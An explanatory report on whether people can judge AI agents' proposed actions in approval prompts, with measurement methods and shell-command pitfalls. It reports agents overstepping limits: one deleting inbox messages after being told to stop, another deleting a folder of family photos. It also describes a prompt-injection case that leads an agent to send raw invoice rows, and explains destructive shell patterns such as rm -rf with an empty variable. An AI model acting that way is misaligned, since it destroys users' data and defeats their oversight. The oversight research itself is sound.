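# Whether users can judge the consequences of actions an AI agent proposes

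## What does an approval prompt ask a person to judge?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools, such as a terminal, a mailbox or a database, to complete a task that a person gave it. A chatbot without tools can only produce text, while an agent can delete a file, move a meeting or pay an invoice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, similarly define agents as language models combined with other software that runs external tools. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that agents act on their environment "with a degree of autonomy". Approval exists because the person sets the goal but the agent picks the steps, and the person may want to look at a step before it happens.

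### How a proposed action reaches the screen

Agent products follow much the same sequence. A person types a request in ordinary language. The model has a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the fields it accepts, and it writes a call that names one tool and gives values for its fields. A call that has been written but not yet run is a proposed action. The program around the model checks the proposed action against its permission rules, then runs it, blocks it or pauses for a person's decision. If it pauses, it displays an approval prompt, the screen that shows the proposed action and lets a person allow or refuse it. Whoever answers is the reviewer, whatever their expertise. If the reviewer allows the action, the program runs it and returns the result to the model, which writes the next call.

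The program, not the model, enforces the stop at an approval prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. Her instruction was text for the model to read, not a check that the software enforced.

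Proposed actions commonly take one of three forms. One is a shell command, a line of text that tells a computer to run a program. Anthropic documents the approval prompt for such a command in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The prompt shows the title "Bash command" (Bash is a widely used shell, the program that reads these lines), the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The reviewer can approve the command, approve it and skip future questions about commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to automatic review, or refuse. The command runs the automatic checks that programmers have written for their project, and it is normally harmless.

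An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. An API request is one of these, often sent over the internet to a service like a calendar or a shop. An approval prompt might show `GET /calendar/events?date=2026-12-07`, which fetches one day's entries and changes nothing. The same request may also appear as a tool name, such as `list_events`, with the date beside it.

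A database is an organised store of records, and a query is an instruction to find or change some of them. When an approval prompt shows `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE status = 'unpaid';`, the agent is proposing to count the unpaid orders without changing them.

Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only shell commands, such as `ls`, which lists files, without asking for approval. Reviewers therefore mostly see harder cases: commands that write, delete or reach the network, and commands that the program could not classify.

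### Four judgements

To answer an approval prompt well, a reviewer has to judge the action's direct and indirect effects, whether it fits what the user asked for, and whether it can be undone.

Much of this list comes from work on phone apps. For *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) ran four workshops with 12 specialists in language models, app interfaces and AI safety, and developed ten categories of impact. These include effects on the user, effects on other people, reversibility, and any effects that remain after the action is reversed. The scheme assumes that an action carries out a person's directions, so it has no category for actions nobody wanted. Someone reviewing an agent's proposed action cannot make that assumption. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered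 the questions on permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task.

A folder-tidying job that went wrong in February 2026 involves all four. The investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to organise his wife's desktop. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, he allowed it to delete "temporary office files", and it deleted a folder of more than 15,000 family photos. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the event to 7 February and treats it as Davidov's allegation. The published accounts mention his general permission but no prompt for the command that deleted the photos. Suppose a prompt had shown him that command just before it ran. He would have seen `rm -rf` followed by the name of a folder.

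The direct change is the loss of the folder and everything in it. `rm` removes files, and the letters after it extend the removal to all contents and suppress confirmation prompts. Somebody who knows this still has to know what the folder holds, and the agent was wrong about that. In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, the agent explained that its script had run the command on what it took for a separate, empty folder.

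An action can also have side effects, which are changes beyond the one named in its text. Deleting a calendar entry may send a cancellation notice to every guest. In Davidov's case, the photos also disappeared from iCloud Drive, although the `rm -rf` command contains no reference to iCloud. iCloud Drive is Apple's synchronised storage, where deleting a file on one device removes it from the others.

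Judging whether the deletion fit Davidov's request should have been easy. He wanted temporary office files gone, and a reviewer doesn't need to know the shell to see that wedding pictures are something else. But if the reviewer believes the folder is empty, removing it looks like the tidying he asked for. A mistake about the direct change then leads to a mistake about fit.

The deletion could be undone for 30 days through an iCloud feature that Davidov had not known to check. Files deleted through the terminal skip the Trash, and neither Time Machine, Apple's backup program, nor standard disk recovery brought the photos back. Apple's support staff then pointed him to the iCloud feature, which keeps removed files for that period, and the photos were restored.

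The text of the command would have given him part of the first answer and none of the other three. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that conventional approval prompts give a reviewer only part of what is about to happen. The reviewer also needs to know exactly what is about to happen, what the user allowed, and how earlier steps connect the two.

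Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners judge a request by its scope, its apparent risk, its match with the task and their familiarity with the agent, instead of assessing it fully. Deletion often makes them cautious, and 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it. That habit is reasonable and might have made Davidov pause, but he still would not have known what was in the folder.

### Three ways an approval goes wrong

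From the outside, every mistaken approval looks alike: somebody pressed Yes. There are at least three different reasons why they might have.

The person may not have read the prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These are self-reports, so careful reading is probably less common than the figures suggest. One interviewee said that careful review defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

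A person can also read an approval prompt carefully and still not understand it. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described this problem in a feature request titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. When the agent proposed a chain of commands or a tool the user rarely touched, the user had to stop, look up each part elsewhere, and guess whether the whole line would do what they intended. A reply on the thread, apparently from Cursor's staff, agreed that the approval card showed why the agent had paused but not what the command does.

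In the remaining case, the person understands every word but lacks the facts needed to judge the request. Hossain and colleagues give an example from bookkeeping. A user wants an agent to check supplier invoices and then email an outside auditor the totals, without the underlying rows. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains planted instructions, and copies raw invoice rows into a file named `report.csv`. It then proposes to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's rule because it contains the raw rows. Even a reviewer skilled at reading prompts would have to open the file or see its history to discover this.

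Inattention, misunderstanding and missing information can be hard to tell apart in practice. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues approved an action expecting one result and got another. The practitioner may have misread the prompt or lacked a relevant fact. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Fewer and better-timed prompts may help with inattention, and explanations of the command may help a reader who doesn't understand it, but neither shows the bookkeeping reviewer where the rows in `report.csv` came from.

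Comprehension here means being able to say correctly what a proposed action will change, for whom, and whether it can be undone. A reviewer may lack the skill or the information to do this, and the rest of the discussion covers those two failures. Inattention is a separate problem, with its own long literature on security warnings and consent dialogs, but it distorts measurements of the other two. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. That figure alone is not enough to tell how many testers misunderstood a command and how many never looked.

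### Who now answers these prompts

Programmers still see many approval prompts, although Anthropic's Claude Code now has a second model review most actions unless the user picks manual mode. But the prompts have spread well past programming. In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner walked through five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI: two chatbots connected to outside accounts, two desktop agents, and a version of ChatGPT that operates a remote browser. Four asked the user to make at least some decisions, but the browser agent offered no way to approve or deny its actions.

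Cowork is the clearest case of an agent for people who do not program. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* promotes it to marketing, sales and legal teams with the assurance that "Deleting anything needs your approval." Universities have started to write rules for its use. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* tells users to stop the agent if it opens files or sites they did not mention, and recommends manual approval for sensitive work. Companies also aim agents at consumers. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, collected 102 agent products, excluding those meant for users with specialised knowledge, and watched 31 people try two popular ones. The participants were generally impressed, but they also encountered agents that acted as if they had already earned users' trust and produced more messages than participants could comfortably follow.

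Yan, who studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds, points out that such users have to judge spending, publishing, deletion and access to private data across tools whose technical names do not mention any of these actions. The set of tools can also change during a task, as an agent discovers new ones from services it connects to. Independent developers write many of the names and descriptions, and no central authority verifies that a description covers everything a tool does.

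Agents let people request command-line work in plain language, but this may have made the commands harder to check. De Masi (2026), in *Terminal Is All You Need*, is more optimistic. He argues that text-based agents are unusually open to inspection because every proposed action appears as readable text in the same stream as the agent's reasoning. He also argues that plain language has removed the old barrier to the command line. This is true of making requests, since a user can ask for all Python files larger than 1MB without typing `find . -name "*.py" -size +1M -exec ls -lh {} +`. But before agents, a person who could not write that line would seldom have had to decide whether it should run. A programmer who gets stuck on it can at least tell which part to look up. A salesperson may not know that `-exec` is the part to worry about, because it lets `find` run another program on whatever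 it finds. In this command the other program is `ls`, which is harmless.

De Masi concedes that oversight gets difficult whenever an agent operates an application that its user does not fully understand. Anthropic concedes more in *Use Claude Cowork safely*, its advice to office workers. It tells them they "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command" and should instead watch for unexpected patterns, such as a task expanding beyond what they asked for. It also tells them that they remain responsible for everything the agent does on their behalf.

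## How can a person's understanding of a proposed action be measured?

Researchers can record what a reviewer does at an approval prompt, or ask the reviewer what the action would do. The two results often don't match. Someone who refuses a command may have understood it, or may refuse anything that looks technical. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) ran into this problem with phone apps in *Android Permissions*. Their study is still a good model because they measured attention, comprehension and behaviour separately.

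### The Android permission study

In 2011, a person installing an Android app saw a final page listing the app's permissions, such as "Read contact data", and could accept them all or cancel. Those permissions gave the app ongoing abilities, whereas an agent's approval prompt usually concerns one action. But in both cases, the person has to work out from a short technical text what saying yes would allow.

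Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in person. To measure attention, they asked the interviewees to install a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing. The researchers noted who mentioned or clicked on the permissions, then asked each person what had been on the page they had just passed. Of the 24 people counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the list existed, and ten did not know about it. In the online survey, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions before their latest download, which is close to the four in 24 observed in the interviews.

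The researchers tested comprehension in three ways. Online, each person answered three multiple-choice questions from a set of 11 about what a permission lets an app do. Respondents got 21% of the answers right, and only eight of 302 people (2.6%) got all three. In person, participants opened the permission list of an app they had used recently, read the entries aloud and explained them. On average, 39% of a person's explanations were correct. The researchers then asked whether that app could send text messages without the owner's knowledge. Nine of the 25 participants answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

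Refusing a permission does not show that a person understands it. Five interviewees could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Two of them did very badly when asked to explain permissions, and one of those two explained none correctly. A study that counted only refusals would have scored both as successes.

### Quizzes and predictions

Researchers can quiz people, before a proposed action runs, on which of several changes it would cause. Quizzes require few resources, everyone answers the same questions, and researchers can write wrong options that reveal particular misunderstandings. For example, Felt and colleagues included "Add new events to your calendar" as a wrong answer to a question about what permission to *read* a calendar allows, and 11.4% of the people who got that question chose it.

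The score depends heavily on how answers are marked. Felt and colleagues gave credit only when someone ticked every correct option and no wrong one. Under that rule, 21% of answers passed, but 53% contained at least one correct option. The strict rule seems right for approval prompts, because a reviewer who knows that a command deletes a folder, but not that it also deletes the synchronised copy, doesn't know enough to approve it.

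Defining a term correctly is also weaker evidence of understanding than applying it correctly. One interviewee asked the researchers what the permission to send SMS messages meant and repeated their explanation correctly. She then said that her app, which had that permission, could not send text messages.

In free prediction, the reviewer says what an action will change, for whom, and whether it can be undone, without the hints that multiple-choice options provide. The researcher then runs the action on a copy of the system and compares the result with the prediction. Suppose an agent proposes to delete Thursday's meeting, and the reviewer predicts that the entry will vanish from her calendar and that she can restore it. On the copy, the entry vanishes, but six guests also receive a cancellation email, which nobody can unsend. She has predicted one effect, missed another, and overestimated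 how much she can undo. The marking scheme that Felt and colleagues used for spoken explanations suits such answers because it separates incomplete ones from overly broad ones. Reviewers will tend to approve too much if they miss effects and refuse too much if they imagine extra ones.

Comparing predictions with a real run also protects against the researchers' mistakes. Felt and colleagues wrote a question about the camera permission in which two of the four options were about pictures taken by other apps. They later found that every app could view and edit the photo library without permission, which made all four options correct.

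Free prediction takes more work than a quiz, since someone has to build a copy of the machine and grade the written predictions. The copy also has to resemble the real machine, because a command that removes an empty folder in the laboratory may remove 15,000 photos on someone's desktop.

Some questions have a definite answer that researchers can check without a copy or a marker. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers whether assertions about short functions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of the function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Testing only correct assertions would have made them look fairly competent.

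### Planted harmful actions

Researchers can also mix harmful actions in with ordinary ones and measure the catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions that reviewers refuse. Anthropic, for instance, replaced one approval prompt in each tester's session with a dangerous command. This method tests whether reviewers stop harmful actions without giving them a quiz that would make them more cautious, but it doesn't show why someone approved an action.

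Reviewers sometimes understand an action that goes beyond the task and approve it because they like it. In Yan's experiment, an agent proposed 18 actions over a simulated day, and seven of them went beyond the task. One of these was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of the 34 people who had to decide on every action themselves allowed it. The prompt described the call in plain language, so most of them probably knew what they were allowing. Yan therefore treats what the task authorised and what the person prefers as separate standards.

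People also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for risk reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yan's three annotators agreed much more when they labelled what 120 tools do and what kind of data they handle, with scores of 0.88 or above on comparable scales. The materials were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people may agree more easily on what an action does than on whether it is too risky. That would be a good reason to score comprehension against an action's effects rather than a verdict of "harmful".

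Researchers learn more from a planted error when they also record how people looked for it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. Two tasks contained an error that passed the automatic checks. The programmers judged finished code rather than a proposed action, but the method would work for either.

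In 65 of the 71 usable attempts at these tasks, the programmer did some checking beyond the required test, and in 35 of those the checking produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those 35, the programmer had the evidence on screen but did not see what it meant, which is a failure of comprehension. The six attempts with no further checking look more like inattention, and a catch rate would not have distinguished the two kinds of failure.

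### Separating understanding from suspicion

Researchers need to measure both the catch rate and the over-blocking rate, the share of harmless actions that reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refuses everything can catch every threat without understanding any of the actions. In the browser game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

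Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements about faint sights and sounds, combines the two rates. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. When the theory is applied to approval, each proposed action gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and the reviewer refuses if that impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions vary from action to action, and those from harmful actions are stronger on average but overlap with those from harmless ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, so it measures how well the reviewer separates harmful from harmless actions. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, so it measures how readily the reviewer refuses.

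Let H be the catch rate and F the over-blocking rate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer refuses harmful and harmless actions equally often. A negative c means that the reviewer refuses readily, and a positive c means that they approve readily. (Psychologists call a positive c "conservative", which is confusing here, because it describes a reviewer who lets most things through.)

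In an invented example, reviewer A refuses 90% of harmful actions and 80% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 1.28 − 0.84, or about 0.44, and a c of about −1.06. Reviewer B refuses 50% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.64 and a c of about 0.82. A refuses far more harmful actions, but B is much better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. With d′ unchanged, A would refuse only about 11% of harmful actions if it refused 5% of harmless ones, as B does, while B would refuse over 99% of harmful actions at A's 80% rate.

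The same formulas work on a quiz. The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues flagged 49% of incorrect assertions as incorrect (H), but also 26% of correct ones (F), which gives a pooled d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.3. They were poor at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones, and they leaned towards accepting.

Participants in *The Geometry of Suspicion*, a study of phishing emails, were broadly similar in their ability to tell phishing from legitimate messages (d′) but varied widely in how readily they flagged a message. Those who scored higher on a cybersecurity questionnaire caught more of the phishing emails, but their d′ was not significantly higher.

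Screen design can also shift the criterion. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of words, with different kinds of AI help. Overall accuracy was similar in every group, but people who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence to say the theme was present. An approval prompt resembles a recommendation, since the agent has already picked the action and often gives a reason for it. A new prompt design could therefore change how often people refuse without improving their understanding of the action.

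Sensitivity has limits as a measure of comprehension. A reviewer who has learned to refuse every command that starts with `rm` may earn a respectable d′ without being able to say what any of those commands would remove. There are also practical problems:

- If a reviewer refuses all of the harmful actions or none of them, d′ becomes infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a simple correction: add 0.5 to the count and divide by the number of trials plus one. Ten refusals out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.
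- Both rates have to be known. Anthropic published no over-blocking rate for its 1,053 testers, so nobody can work out a d′ from their 13.6% catch rate.
- If reviewers almost never refuse harmless actions, the over-blocking rate has no room to fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a declining catch rate is then ambiguous, because people may be getting worse at spotting the target or merely more reluctant to report it.

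### When harmful actions are rare

Suppose a reviewer is much better than either A or B, with a catch rate of 90% and an over-blocking rate of 5% (a d′ of about 2.9). This reviewer answers 100,000 approval prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful.

If 100 of 100,000 proposed actions are harmful, a reviewer who refuses 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones will make 90 correct refusals and 4,995 needless ones. Fewer than 2% of the refusals stop anything harmful. In a laboratory where half of the 100,000 prompts were harmful, the same reviewer, with the same skill, would make 45,000 correct refusals and 2,500 needless ones, so about 95% of the refusals would be correct.

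To bring the needless refusals down to 90 without missing any more harmful actions, the reviewer would need an over-blocking rate of about 0.09%, which would be hard for anyone to achieve. The 4,995 needless refusals may still be acceptable, because each may take a minute to explain, while a missed deletion may erase a family's photographs. But a person who has seen dozens of refusals turn out to be pointless has a reason to stop refusing.

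Accuracy is a poor measure under these conditions. Someone who approves all 100,000 prompts without reading them is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the skilled reviewer.

### Confidence, thinking aloud and self-report

A reviewer can stop and ask about a command she knows she doesn't understand, but will proceed without asking if she is wrong and certain. Researchers therefore ask people how confident they are in their judgements and check whether that confidence is calibrated. For example, about 80% of the judgements people make with 80% confidence should be right.

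The usual score is the Brier score. For each judgement, it takes the stated probability of being right, subtracts 1 if the judgement was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Someone who claims 90% confidence scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. A reviewer who claims 80% confidence but is right only half the time scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by always claiming 50%. The score reflects both knowledge and calibration, so it isn't a pure measure of either. Hossain and colleagues report it alongside unsafe approvals, legitimate approvals and comprehension.

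Many studies instead ask people to rate their confidence on a scale. A rating of 4 out of 5 is not a probability, but researchers can still compare the ratings for right and wrong judgements. In these comparisons, confidence tends to be a poor guide to accuracy. The programmers tested by Kaufman and colleagues averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers gave a confidence rating in 43 tasks where they missed the silent defect, and 34 of those ratings were a 4 or a 5. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that helped 12 people find an agent's errors faster. With the display, they were not meaningfully more accurate, but they were more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

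Asking people to think aloud gives some idea of why they go wrong. Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to talk through five assertions each. Eleven of the 50 judgements were wrong, and in seven of those the person had relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent working on an online food order logged that it had added three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained only two. That participant would have got full marks on a quiz about the log's wording. Thinking aloud takes about an hour per person, which keeps the numbers small, and people who have to explain themselves may think harder than they would at work.

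Self-report is the easiest method to use and the least reliable. In the survey by Felt and colleagues, 56.7% of respondents claimed to have turned down an app because of its permissions, but in the interviews only 20% could give details when asked. Yan's participants felt about equally in control under three permission systems, although one let through noticeably more actions that went beyond the task.

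Self-ratings may still help to compare two prompts when the same person rates both, even if they can't be used to compare two people. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who rated themselves as more thorough than their colleagues had not checked more. But when the same programmer gave one task a higher rating than another, they had usually spent longer on that task and were more likely to have caught the defect.

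### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Experiments contain far more threats than real use does. Half of the proposals in the study by Hossain and colleagues were malicious, as were about a third of the commands in the browser game. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that researchers can shift participants' criterion for calling something a target by changing the frequency of targets, the instructions or the rewards. People who often see harmful actions will usually refuse more readily, so this probably inflates laboratory catch rates.

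Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that such alertness fades quickly. Their programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Participants have nothing to lose, which probably lowers catch rates. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he or she would check more if the work were serious. Anthropic's testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. A person may not care about a stranger's folder, and also doesn't know what is in it, whereas they might know what is in their own.

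People behave differently when they know what a researcher is looking for. To hide their interest in privacy, Felt and colleagues introduced themselves as computer science students, advertised under the name of a colleague with no online presence, and did not raise privacy until participants had finished installing apps. Anthropic's testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw their results halfway through, a warning that people at work don't get, and one of them began to suspect "a trap". The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though some of the increase may be due to practice.

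Finally, a quiz can change people's later answers and decisions. Felt and colleagues asked their online respondents about cancelled installations only after the quiz on permissions, and they suspect that the quiz inflated the 56.7% figure. Feedback can have a similar effect. Benk and Miller gave people feedback during training, and d′ was higher in every group in the next test. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording decisions first and asking about comprehension afterwards, as Felt and colleagues did in their interviews. If the same people then have to review more actions, a separate group should take the quiz, because people who have taken it no longer decide as ordinary users would.

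## Why is it hard to tell from its text what a shell command will do?

The shell first rewrites a command line, then starts the programs named in the result. An approval prompt shows the line before the rewriting. When a reviewer allows `rm *.log`, the shell replaces `*.log` with the names of the matching files in the folder at that moment and passes those names to `rm`.

### From the text to the effect

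The POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024) sets out the order in which a shell processes a command, and the common shells on Linux and macOS largely follow it. The shell breaks the line into words and checks whether the command name is an alias, a user-defined abbreviation. For example, `rm` may delete files at once on one machine but ask before each deletion on another, where it is an alias for `rm -i`.

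Next the shell fills in variables. A variable is a named piece of stored text, and the shell replaces `$DEST` with the text stored in `DEST`. The command `cp report.pdf "$DEST"` may add a copy to a backup folder, but if `DEST` holds the name of an existing file, the command overwrites that file. A line can also contain another command inside `$( )`. The shell runs that inner command first and puts its output into the line. So `echo $(rm notes.txt)` deletes a file, although `echo` only prints text, and `rm $(cat old.txt)` deletes the files listed in `old.txt`.

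When the shell replaces a variable with its value, it splits the value into separate words at each space, unless the variable is in quotation marks. Suppose `FILE` holds `tax return.pdf`. `rm "$FILE"` deletes that file, but `rm $FILE` tries to delete two others, `tax` and `return.pdf`. The intended file remains, and the command could delete an unrelated file called `tax`. Greg's Wiki's *Word Splitting* explains that this happens after the shell has processed the spaces in the command itself, so the command's text doesn't show where the value will be split.

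A wildcard such as `*` doesn't show which files a command will affect. In *NaSh*, a design for a shell that accepts plain language, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) point out that the request "Delete all log files in the /logs directory" doesn't specify whether to include subfolders, what counts as a log file, or what to do with a hidden file such as `.system.log`. An agent might propose `rm /logs/*.log`, which looks like a faithful translation but skips files in subfolders. It also skips hidden files unless an option called `dotglob` is on, according to *Filename Expansion*, part of GNU's manual for the Bash shell. If no file matches, Bash may pass on the pattern unchanged, drop it or refuse to run the command, depending on two other options.

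Even a name without variables or wildcards can refer to different things. `rm -rf build` deletes the `build` folder inside the working directory (the folder the shell is currently in), which an earlier `cd` command may have changed. A name can also belong to a symbolic link, which points to another file or folder. If `archive` is a link to a folder on an external drive, `rm -rf archive/*` deletes files on that drive.

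A command's effect can also depend on which files and folders already exist. *ShellVis* (Horowitz and Heer, 2026) describes a script that sorts photos by year with commands like `mv DSC_0004.jpg 2022`. If there is a folder called `2022`, the photo moves into it. If there isn't, `mv` renames the photo to `2022`, and the next photo from that year overwrites it.

Finally, the shell connects programs to files and to each other. The symbol `>` sends a program's output to a file and normally replaces the file's contents, so `cat`, which usually only displays a file, can overwrite one. The symbol `|`, a pipe, feeds the output of one program into the next. In `find . -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm`, the part after the pipe contains no file names and deletes whatever files `find` lists.

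### A clean-up line with an empty variable

Suppose an agent has finished building a website and proposes to clear its temporary folder with `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*`. The quotation marks are in the right place, and clearing temporary files fits the task. The table shows two examples of how the shell processes this command.

| Step | `WORKDIR` holds `/home/ana/site/tmp` | `WORKDIR` is empty |
|---|---|---|
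| Text on the approval prompt | `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*` | `rm -rf "$WORKDIR"/*` |
| The shell fills in the variable | `/home/ana/site/tmp/*` | `/*` |
| The shell expands the wildcard | `/home/ana/site/tmp/cache` and `/home/ana/site/tmp/old.log` | `/bin`, `/boot`, `/dev`, `/etc`, `/home` and the rest |
| `rm` deletes | One folder and one file, both temporary | Everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete |

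A single slash is the name of the root folder, which contains every other folder, including any attached drives. As a safeguard, the version of `rm` on most Linux machines normally refuses to operate on `/`, as GNU's *Treating / specially* explains. But in this example `rm` never receives `/`. As a reader commented under GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015), the shell has already replaced the pattern with `/bin`, `/boot` and so on, and `rm` accepts those.

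A variable can easily end up empty. If the agent's program starts a fresh shell for each command, a value the agent set in one command may be gone by the next. A misspelt name has the same result, because a shell normally treats an unset variable as empty text.

Careful programmers write `"${WORKDIR:?}"/*` instead, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty or missing. A reviewer who knows this notation can rule out the disaster from the text alone, but can't tell which folder the command will empty. A more general setting, `set -u`, stops the shell when a command uses an unset variable, but not when the variable is set to an empty value. *What are the advantages and disadvantages of using set -u*, on Greg's Wiki, lists the objection that the setting breaks many error-free scripts.

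### The Steam bug

The same mistake reached the public in January 2015 through Steam, Valve's game shop and launcher. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces the original report, which a Linux user, keyvin, filed on 14 January. Keyvin had moved the Steam folder to another drive and left a symbolic link in its old place. Steam would not start, crashed, and then reinstalled itself, apparently successfully. Keyvin then found that Steam had deleted every file the user owned, including those on a 3-terabyte external drive that held the backups. Most of the important files were also in the cloud.

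Other users traced the deletion to Steam's start-up script, which contained this line under the comment "# Scary!":

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

A command in Steam for Linux was meant to clear out Steam's own folder before a reinstallation. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* (2015) explains that when `STEAMROOT` was empty, the command told the computer to delete everything from the root folder down. File permissions protected the operating system but not the user's own files.

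Another line in the script was supposed to work out the value:

`STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"`

Here `$0` holds the name under which the script was started, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and whatever follows it, which should leave the script's folder. The shell enters that folder and prints its full path, which becomes the value of `STEAMROOT`. If the shell can't enter the folder, it prints nothing, and `STEAMROOT` is empty. This can happen when someone starts the script as plain `steam.sh`, because there is no slash to remove and the shell looks for a folder called `steam.sh`, which it doesn't find.

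It is less clear what happened on keyvin's machine. Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024) concludes that, probably, `STEAMROOT` was empty and a second variable without a value triggered the reinstallation. Valve said that it had heard from only "a handful" of affected users and had been unable to reproduce the bug, according to PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux*. It added checks anyway, and by 20 January Linux Today's *Linux Is Safe Again, Valve Fixes Steam Bug* (2015) reported a fix. A GamingOnLinux reader quoted the code from the test release, which ran the deletion only if `STEAMROOT` was not empty.

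*Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), which gives a mathematical account of what shells do, attributes the bug to a misunderstanding of expansion. That is fair, since a programmer who had thought about the empty case would have added the check. But whoever wrote "# Scary!" had seen that the line was dangerous, and Valve's staff, who had the whole script and a description of the accident, could not reproduce it on their machines. The text of the line showed that a disaster was possible, but whether it would occur depended on how the user's disk was arranged.

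### When the text only names something else

Keyvin could not have judged the deletion, because the only visible step was starting Steam. Much of what coding agents propose is similar, in that the visible text names a file whose contents determine what happens. This is called indirection.

A common example is `npm run analyze`. The program `npm` manages JavaScript projects, and `run analyze` makes it run the command listed under "analyze" in the project's `package.json` file. That command might be `node report.js`, which runs a program that measures the size of the website, or it might be `rm -rf data && node report.js`, which deletes a folder first. The approval prompt is the same in both cases. To find out what the first version does, a reviewer would also have to read `report.js` and any files it loads.

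The agent may have edited any of these files earlier in the session. The reviewer may have approved the edit as one of dozens, without connecting it to a command that came half an hour later. The security blogger shmulc writes that edits to a project already determine what a trusted command will later execute, but that the delay makes permission to edit and permission to run the command look separate. If the reviewer also chose to skip future questions about the command, the approval covers every later version of the file. The `npm test` command in Anthropic's sample prompt is normally harmless, but only because of what the project's files normally contain.

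Installing a package can also run commands, which is less obvious because installing sounds like downloading. In a demonstration by shmulc, `npm install` ran a command in a tiny package that printed a message after installation. A hostile package could put any other command there. The `--ignore-scripts` option prevents this, but some packages then fail because they need to run code during installation. Among other package managers, pnpm lets the user approve such scripts, and Bun runs them only for packages it treats as trusted.

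Git, the program that most programmers use to record versions of their code, can automatically run small programs in a project called hooks, so `git commit` may do more than save a version. After `git remote set-url` changes the stored address, the same `git push` command sends the code somewhere else.

A reviewer can read the command `npm run analyze` and learn almost nothing about what it will do. De Masi argues that text-based agents are easy to inspect because each action appears as readable text, but this argument is weakest for commands like this one.

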